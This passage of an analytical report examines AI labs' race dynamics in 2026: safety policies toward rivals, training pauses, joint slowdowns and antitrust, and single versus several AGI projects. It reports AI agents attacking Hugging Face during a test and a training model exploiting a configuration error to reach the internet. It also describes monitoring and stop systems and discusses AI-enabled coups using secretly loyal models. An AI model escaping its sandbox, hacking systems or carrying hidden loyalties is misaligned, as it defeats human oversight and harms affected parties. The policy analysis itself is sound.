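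| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor is close and has weak or unknown safeguards | No specific commitment to delay |

The appendix doesn't cover the situation in the last row, which is the one that worries Anthropic most. One careless rival is enough to create that situation, because the second commitment requires good evidence about every close competitor. The first commitment would be hard to trigger in a race like the one in 2026, when leads lasted weeks and the best models were sometimes secret. The policy also doesn't define a "significant" lead in weeks or months.

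The first two commitments apply only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress and further acceleration looks likely. Anthropic says none of its models had qualified by November, so its promise to use a lead for safety has not yet been tested.

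Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that the company can still pause when its policy doesn't require it, and version 3.4 of the policy adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. Anthropic has also made it harder to justify going ahead by citing rivals' risks. If it does so when it thinks the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish an analysis comparing its safeguards with theirs. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and one other officer can approve it.

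### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* starts from a firmer rule than Anthropic's. A model with "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm worse, needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability, which could create new routes to severe harm, needs sufficient safeguards during development as well. These requirements apply whether OpenAI is ahead of its rivals or behind them.

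There is an exception if another developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its own requirements in that area, but only after rigorously confirming what the rival has done and only if it meets three conditions:

- it judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- it publicly acknowledges the change
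- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to prove it

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this exception when OpenAI published it. The third condition does limit a race to the bottom. If OpenAI and one rival both followed it, neither could start one by relaxing its safeguards below the other's. A careless third company could still lead both to weaken their safeguards, though they would have to stay somewhat safer than it.

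Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't use the exception. When its safety advisory group decides whether safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The same safeguards could look more acceptable if several companies already sold similar models with weak protection.

OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because the text no longer suited the systems it was building. The new rules could keep, tighten or remove the exception.

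The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they would do little good if only one company used them. Google DeepMind says its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers do something similar. This gives Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's exception gives OpenAI, because Google DeepMind doesn't promise to stay safer than a careless rival.

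Anthropic's first commitment fits the race model best, since both link a leader's caution to the size of its lead. But the model covers only information about capability, while the policies also depend on information about safety. Anthropic can't match a rival's protections if it doesn't know what they are. In November, OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) access to its internal systems. Their public reports could provide some of the evidence that Anthropic's second commitment requires. Learning that rivals are careful can therefore reduce risk, even though learning how close they are can increase it.

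### Who slowed down in 2026?

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down in the summer. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's longest hold was on a large run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and being rewarded for good results.

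The second halt began after a model in training exploited a configuration error on 20 September, reached the internet and contacted an outside chatbot before OpenAI stopped it. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

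| Developer | What it held back | How long | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some frontier training, including some for Astra | Two weeks after the July attack | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its large reinforcement learning run for future versions of Astra | Longer than two weeks | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days in September | Resumed on 1 October |
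| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | Released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
| Anthropic | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks in the summer | Released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November |
| Meta | A Muse model | Length not given | Released new Muse models in November |

Anthropic described its pause in its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause covered certain reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic also halted its external cybersecurity evaluations. Meta's delay is known from remarks by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reported in ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Meta was not at the front at the time, so its delay probably did not change who led.

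### What did caution cost OpenAI?

The two-week and 11-day pauses add up to 25 days. At the recent pace, a developer that stopped all progress for that long would lose roughly one point of gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI probably lost less than that from the two pauses, because it didn't stop everything, but it lost some further progress by holding back the large training run for longer.

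OpenAI took back the index record with GPT-6 Astra in September, despite the first pause. Its revenue grew by almost 50% that quarter, so customers didn't leave in large numbers.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably a bigger setback. OpenAI went 75 days between Astra releases, and in that time Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 and Google released Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon. Opus 5.5 was one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in late October. GPT-6.1 Astra might have ranked first if OpenAI had released it as planned.

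OpenAI caught up in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 took the top two places on the Epoch index. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points at 5% of the cost on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). It also cut input and output prices by 20% from GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI chose these comparisons, but they suggest that a few weeks of caution had not ruined the company.

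Rivals benefited from the gap between Astra releases but may not have done anything to exploit it. Opus 5.5 came out two days after the September incident, and Argon eight days after that. Frontier models take months to build, so neither could have been a response to the pause. Fable 5.2 came later, and Anthropic could have used the extra weeks to improve it, but the release date alone doesn't show whether it did. Anthropic also paused in the summer, which would have offset some of the ground OpenAI lost then.

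OpenAI's permanent safeguards could matter more than its pauses. Its new monitoring checks every token a model processes and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. According to Constantin, it adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, its cheaper model, and whenever Astra uses tools.

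With a fixed number of chips, a 20% overhead means about 17% less work. This is the closest thing to a measurement of the race model's trade-off between safety and speed. The loss is smaller than OpenAI's estimated advantage over Anthropic in total computing power at the end of 2025. But it lasts as long as the monitoring does, and a rival that skipped monitoring could run more experiments every day.

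The process has become slower too. In September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. By November a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that the new requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

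Better tools can make precautions less disruptive. OpenAI's Control Room gives each research job its own identifier and can stop one within 35 seconds. If a monitor finds a problem early, OpenAI may be able to stop a single job instead of all its advanced training. This would have the same effect as raising µ in the race model, since a team would gain less by skipping precautions.

### Does a lead buy time for safety?

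Anthropic argues that it should stay at the front because a developer that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. A two-month lead would also give a careful company time to test its best model for six weeks and still release it first. If AI made safety research five times faster, researchers could do in those six weeks what would previously have taken 30.

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is some evidence for this. Anthropic gave up sales and the public record while defenders got a head start on finding software vulnerabilities. But the head start was limited, since Anthropic thought many other companies might have similar models within a year.

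Every developer can make the same argument, however. Suppose three companies each believe they are the most careful, and each skips two weeks of testing to get ahead of the other two. All three release less-tested models two weeks earlier, and none has gained on the others, though each decision looked reasonable to the company that made it. The companies also judge for themselves which of their rivals are less responsible.

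The argument is more convincing when a company says in advance how it will use its lead. Anthropic has partly done this by promising to delay a highly capable model. But the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a rival could catch up before the safety work is finished.

A company doesn't always need a lead to slow down. OpenAI's first pause came when Anthropic's best public model scored about the same as OpenAI's or slightly higher. But OpenAI was developing Astra at the time, so it may have known it was about to move ahead.

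## Can a few developers agree to slow down together?

By early December 2026, America's leading AI developers had agreed to let outsiders check their safety work, but not to slow down together. A joint slowdown would probably need Congress or the government to make it lawful, and American officials had mostly responded with suspicion. Talks between the United States and China had produced a hotline for reporting incidents.

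### Why small numbers help, and why they may not be enough

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but each does best if it races while the others slow down, so they all race.

Repeated dealings can change that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two companies each get 3 per round if both slow down and 1 if both race. A company that races alone gets 5, and the one that slowed down gets 0. If each will race for good once it catches the other cheating, keeping the agreement pays when

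δ^k ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

Here δ is how much a company values the next round compared with this one, and k is the number of rounds before anyone notices the cheating. For the agreement to hold, δ has to be at least 0.5 if rivals notice after one round and at least 0.79 if they notice after three. A bigger prize for cheating also makes agreement harder. If racing alone were worth 20, because one burst of automated research could win the race, δ would have to be at least 0.89 even if rivals noticed after one round.

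A small group has fewer promises to keep and monitor, since three companies form three pairs and ten form 45. If each company has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is 73% for three companies and 35% for ten. Frontier training also needs data centres that use as much power as a city and are hard to hide from satellites.

Satellite images can't show whether a data center's chips are training a model or serving customers, and a better training method can't be detected from outside the building. A single refusal can also break an agreement. Amodei has argued that the public is at risk if even one company backs out of its voluntary commitments, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Chinese developers, which have signed none of the American pledges, would be free to continue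 developing their models.

### From OpenAI's charter to the employees' letter

The oldest promise is in OpenAI's charter of April 2018. OpenAI commits to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives a typical trigger, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

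The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether a rival was close enough to AGI and careful enough. Metaculus' October forecast gave only about a 50% chance that anyone in the world would build AGI by the end of 2030, so no single rival was near the charter's trigger. OpenAI was still competing with Anthropic and Google in December.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The forum supports safety research and publishes advice on good practice, but it doesn't decide when its members train or release models. In 2025 the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

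On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, 2026). It also said that society might need "the option to buy time" (Reece, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter, which did not ask for a pause, as a request for tools to use if slowing down ever becomes necessary.

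The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, which had 1,224 signatures a day later. The endorsements committed neither company to anything, because the letter's only request was to the government.

### Amodei's three steps

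Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes its proposals:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators permanent, "employee-like" access. They check whether it follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" AI progress.
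3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China's, while keeping advanced chips out of China.

The second step is the one that would slow the race. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains the possible limits. Companies could cap the computing power used for training, restrict certain kinds of training run or limit the use of AI to improve AI. They could also agree on checkpoints. For example, a model that could break into software by itself would have to pass set safety tests before anyone developed it further. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models became critically dangerous.

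Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the first step. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis expressed support. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman's nor Musk's reply endorsed the full plan. Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could hold back new capabilities from release, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under his version, a company could still use its best model for its own research, where a lead could grow fastest.

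Other chief executives thought the companies could manage without an agreement. Nvidia's Huang said that a company should not release a product if it is unsure the product is safe, as ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports. Zuckerberg argued that customers will never buy a dangerous product, so developers already have a strong reason to fix their models. Neither argument covers a model that does harm before release, as OpenAI's did when it attacked Hugging Face during a test.

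The second step had no visible effect on release dates. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted that launches continued as usual in early October, and all three leading developers released new flagship models in November.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step has made the most progress. On 18 September, Anthropic announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

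A stronger arrangement followed on 15 October, when Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access:

| Tier | Access | Can evaluators publish freely? |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit) | Narrow investigations | No, Anthropic must approve |
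| Second | More information | Yes, apart from redactions they can publicly dispute |
| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Much the same as the second tier |

Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto its findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. These terms are better than the ones the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported that week that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets.

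OpenAI made its agreement with four evaluators, including METR, in November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz credits both companies with letting evaluators in but thinks neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, said in a letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier developers and that their pay should not depend on their findings. Accenture may not meet the first condition, since it makes money helping other companies use AI. Anthropic also funds its evaluation work directly, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund.

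METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that one of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. That connection is a good reason to have several evaluators with different funders, though it doesn't show that METR's findings are biased.

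### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its text, under which each company commits to:

- monitor its models during training and use, and ensure that they don't hack into systems in unintended ways
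- give an internal team the job of checking those controls
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing the results

The companies also promised to meet and set common safety standards. The accord is voluntary and doesn't limit training or releases. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the agreement doesn't create a common auditor or a single testing method. Two companies could therefore both comply while checking very different things.

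Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit evaluators, so their later agreements can't be credited to the accord. The accord may have mattered more for Meta and xAI, which had shown less interest in outside checks. Supporters of legislation can also cite the accord's statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The talks with China

The American and Chinese governments agreed in late September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, after Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington. The US called the talks a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and China called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

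A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it wouldn't slow anyone's research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei welcomed the hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation but cited no agreement to limit AI development.

The American position makes such an agreement harder to reach. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the US restricts its chips. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described his plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and exclude it from global governance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But the US and the Soviet Union agreed on arms limits while restricting trade with each other, so it is possible to combine the two policies.

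### Will Anthropic slow down alone?

Anthropic's October prospectus gives investors little reason to expect a few developers to slow down together. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic will give evaluators access on its own, but says any wider effort to pace frontier development has to include the whole industry. That is consistent with Anthropic's current safety policy, which no longer promises an unconditional pause.

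A month later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Anthropic is using the delay, which is at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment (how well its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend). Anthropic was therefore willing to slow down somewhat on its own. At the recent rate of progress, six weeks of progress amounts to at most 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

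Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation in the same essay. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists them as risk assessments before a company trains or internally uses an advanced model, independent tests backed by government power to block unsafe models, embedded evaluators, a waiting period, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing.

A company would have to wait 60–90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Records on the Epoch index typically last about seven weeks, so a company that waited 90 days while its rivals didn't wait could easily lose first place. If every developer had to wait, none would fall behind by waiting.

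The proposal was poorly received outside Anthropic in its first days, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Some critics wanted it to go further, including Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI permanently.

### When would a joint slowdown break the law?

The Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. But they treat some kinds, such as price fixing and agreements simply to limit output, as illegal "per se", without considering their benefits.

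The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output. In that case, a good safety argument probably wouldn't make the agreement legal. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when an engineers' society said it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings.

The wording and structure of an agreement therefore matter. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have limited their own options by stressing the slowdown. He says in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that they could have proposed common safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect.

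Other specialists are more optimistic. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He would defend it as an "ancillary" restraint, which courts accept because it is necessary for a legitimate joint project.

The table gives likely outcomes under American law. The exact terms could change any of them.

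| Arrangement | Likely position |
|---|---|
| One company delays its own model | Lawful, because there is no agreement |
| Each company admits evaluators under its own contract | Lawful, because rivals don't have to coordinate |
| Companies share technical details of attacks and vulnerabilities | Probably lawful |
| Companies research safety together and set their own release dates | Probably lawful |
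| Companies write common safety standards | Probably lawful if the standards don't shut out competitors |
| Companies agree to stop at a capability checkpoint until a model passes safety tests | Uncertain |
| Companies agree to cap training compute or delay releases | Probably needs an exemption or a government mandate |
| Congress sets the same limit for every developer | Lawful, because companies obey a law instead of making an agreement |

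Companies can also lobby together for that law without breaking antitrust rules. But a president's approval can't replace the law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies were not immune from prosecution for price-fixing even if officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. So the White House accord would not protect the signatories if they used their meetings to agree on release dates.

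AI developers could also face antitrust charges if they agreed on a maximum level of safety. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on emissions technology and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

### What officials have said about an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". By early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

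Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He was giving his personal opinion, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver just to talk.

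The Justice Department was more open to talking. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting". He also pointed to a 2014 government policy statement that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* adds that the statement wouldn't settle whether companies could coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

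The department was reportedly considering new guidance. A company can also use a process called business review to ask whether the department would challenge a proposed plan. A favourable answer would help, but customers or competitors could still sue.

### Is it a cartel?

David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and their request a pretext for a cartel. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. The American Conservative adds that large companies can afford inspections and paperwork that would ruin new ones.

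These critics are right about the incentives. If the leaders agreed to slow down, they could spend less on training while keeping their customers. A rule that applied to every developer could also stop a newcomer from catching up.

One reply to the cartel criticism is that a limit can be restricted to frontier models. Cohere could then carry on while OpenAI waited, which would narrow the leaders' advantage. Congress could also set the limit in public, without giving the companies any exemption. Amodei's November proposals mostly take this route, and he opposes using safety rules to shield companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. The cartel criticism is much stronger against a private agreement on release dates than against such a law.

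### Would a slowdown hand the lead to China?

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't, Curi and colleagues reported. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins".

Amodei replies that the US can slow China at the same time. He wants to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting American data centres remotely, and protect models better against theft and distillation. Mowshowitz thinks America's lead is larger than Amodei claims, because a follower would find it harder to advance the frontier than to copy it.

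Whether a few developers can slow down without China depends mainly on how long the slowdown lasts. If China is about four months behind, a single 90-day delay would use up three-quarters of the lead, assuming that Chinese developers kept their pace. The year or two that Amodei hopes to gain is three to six times the whole lead. Export controls could stretch the lead, and Chinese developers that learn from American models would slow down somewhat too, but these effects would have to be very large to make up for a year. A delay of a few weeks looks feasible without China's agreement, which a delay of years would probably need.

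### Can anyone verify the promises?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Large banks have teams of resident examiners with decades of practice, whereas METR's staff will struggle just to read what Anthropic produces. Mowshowitz also doubts written risk reports because he thinks a company could easily game them. He notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps a separate policy of its own.

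Other security specialists quoted alongside Krell see the access as real progress. Evaluators who can question staff and watch training are more likely to notice problems than those who see only a finished model. They also don't have to find every violation. In the two-company example, cutting the time to detect cheating from three rounds to one made an agreement much easier to sustain.

Some promises are easier to check than others. A 60-day wait leaves records of who used a model and when, but a company's new ideas are hard to count. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each whether the other was keeping a promise to wait, without revealing either one's methods. It couldn't do the same for a company that hadn't given it access.

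## Is one leading project safer than several?

Merging the West's AGI projects into one would end the race between them and might make their models harder to steal. It would also remove the competitors that can expose or outdo a leading project that abuses the technology. That check matters because only a few people could overrule the chief executive of whichever company wins. Several well-regulated projects look safer on balance, partly because the US government has given little sign that it would use a longer lead to slow down.

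### Racing, accidents and theft

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a paper from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change society. A single project would have no Western competitor to beat, so it would have less reason to skip tests.

That benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and governments can regulate several companies. Companies also compete to look responsible, and a single project would lack that pressure. Within hours of Amodei's first essay on pacing AI development, Altman agreed with it, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), and promised to match Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators.

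Several projects also mean several chances for something to go wrong. If each of n projects has a probability p of causing a disaster, and the disasters are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each project has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, three projects have a 27% chance of causing at least one. That is the relevant figure if a single misaligned AGI could do irreversible harm. If the main worry is that nobody will find a way to make AGI safe, three projects are better than one, because the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. Both figures assume that the projects fail independently, so they exaggerate the difference between one project and three. The companies use similar methods and would probably make some of the same mistakes.

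The formula also applies to theft, because a thief needs to break into only one project. If three companies each had a 10% chance of losing their model weights, a merged project would be safer as long as its chance stayed below 27%. The merged project would have more money for security and more help from the government. But it would also be a bigger target, and attackers might strike earlier.

Belfield (2024) writes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that keeping a determined state out of an AI company might require staff to disclose their finances, get approval for foreign travel and work in windowless rooms without their phones. He doubts that any company would do this voluntarily, because it would slow research and make hiring harder. But a government could require three companies to take these measures at once, so better security doesn't depend on a merger.

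Inspectors would find one project easier to watch than three. But they would lose the help of competitors' engineers, who are among the outsiders best able to spot a false claim.

### Would centralising reduce racing with China?

The argument that a single project would be safer starts from the size of America's lead. If the US is further ahead, it has less need to hurry and more time to pause before building something dangerous. Merging the leading US projects could lengthen that lead by pooling their chips. By Epoch's median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic together had 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 2.6 times as many as OpenAI alone.

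Forethought gives several reasons why the lead might not grow. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might centralise too, try harder to steal the weights or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading American company is 24 months from AGI and a Chinese project moving at the same pace is 28 months away.

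| Effect of centralising | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No centralisation | 24 months | 28 months | 4 months |
| US speeds up by 20%, China doesn't respond | 20 months | 28 months | 8 months |
| Both speed up by 20% | 20 months | 23.3 months | 3.3 months |
| US speeds up by 20%, China by 40% | 20 months | 20 months | none |
| Bureaucracy slows the US by 10% | 26.7 months | 28 months | 1.3 months |

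A Chinese speed-up of about 17% would cancel the benefit of a 20% American one. China has fewer chips to pool, which makes a large response harder, but it could put more money and electricity into a national project.

A longer lead reduces racing only if the people in charge use it to slow down. Forethought warns that a project created to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead. Later events support this warning. In October 2026 Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force and told him to keep America first. Clayton, who had already rejected a pause, said "The risk of not being first is high," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026). The claim that a single American project would reduce racing with China is therefore one of the weakest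 arguments for creating one, at least under this administration.

### Could the leaders of a single project seize power?

People who want to seize power today need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and any of them can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check by doing their jobs. They identify three dangers:

- Leaders could build an AI workforce that is loyal only to them.
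- Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, even after other institutions start using them.
- A few people could keep the best AI for planning, weapons development or hacking to themselves.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* says that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to attempt a coup using AI, and warns that one could happen even in an established democracy. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a more extreme case, in which AI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government without a coup.

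Competition makes exclusive access harder to maintain, because a company that keeps its best model to itself loses customers to one that doesn't. It also leaves more independent experts who could find a secret loyalty in a model. It does much less to prevent concentration of power inside a company, since an executive at one of several projects could still restrict the best unreleased model to a small circle.

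A single project could have limits built in. It could be restricted to training and testing models, while many private companies adapted them and sold access. The law could also ban it from lobbying or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson think such rules would be less reliable than competition, since a powerful project could get them changed or ignore them. They tentatively conclude that centralising would do more harm than good, but stress that the answer is very uncertain.

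Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion depends partly on how likely AI is to escape human control, which they put below 10%. If centralising halved that risk but added five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, someone who put the risk of losing control at 10% would expect no net benefit, while someone who put it at 40% would expect the total risk to fall by 15 points. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that centralising would reduce the risk of losing control by much, because they expect China to respond.

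### A partnership between America, its allies and the companies

Belfield proposes a US-led public-private partnership that would include both allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands and companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. He ranks it against private projects and a purely American one on seven properties.

| Type of project | Best of the three at | Second at | Worst at |
|---|---|---|---|
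| Private companies | Feasibility | Avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, preventing misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| American government | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, preventing misuse |
| Partnership with allies | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, avoiding conflict, preventing misuse | Security | Feasibility |

In one researcher's judgement, the partnership ranks first on five of the seven properties but last on feasibility.

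He bases the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access while the US stays in charge. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one model as a trial. If that went well, it would expand by absorbing the remaining private and national projects. Governments could encourage those projects to join by giving the partnership priority for new chips, or by barring chipmakers from selling to anyone else.

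Belfield argues that including allies would make the project less frightening to China, because an American president would struggle to persuade them all to join a surprise attack in secret. The partners would also share information about training runs, and they could show some of it to China as reassurance. But he expects the US government to make the final decisions, so the allies' main protection would be the threat to leave. That threat might have little effect once the project had AGI.

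Sharing the cost is a weaker reason to form the partnership than it was in 2024. Belfield thought a training run possible by 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars, close to the limit of what the biggest companies could spend. By late 2026, some forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to each have that much power within months, and Anthropic had committed to spending on that scale by itself.

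Forethought has discussed another international design, an "Intelsat model" named after the satellite consortium founded in 1964. The model would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of a weapon or a science project. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out another version in detail, with a draft treaty.

### How many companies can the market support?

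Even if several projects are safer, the market may not keep them all alive. The economist Anton Korinek and the policy researcher Jai Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), argue that the economics of large AI models favour a few big companies. A developer pays for training before it has any customers, and each extra customer then costs comparatively little. If F is the fixed cost, q is the number of tasks sold and c is the cost of running one task, the average cost of a task is

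F/q + c

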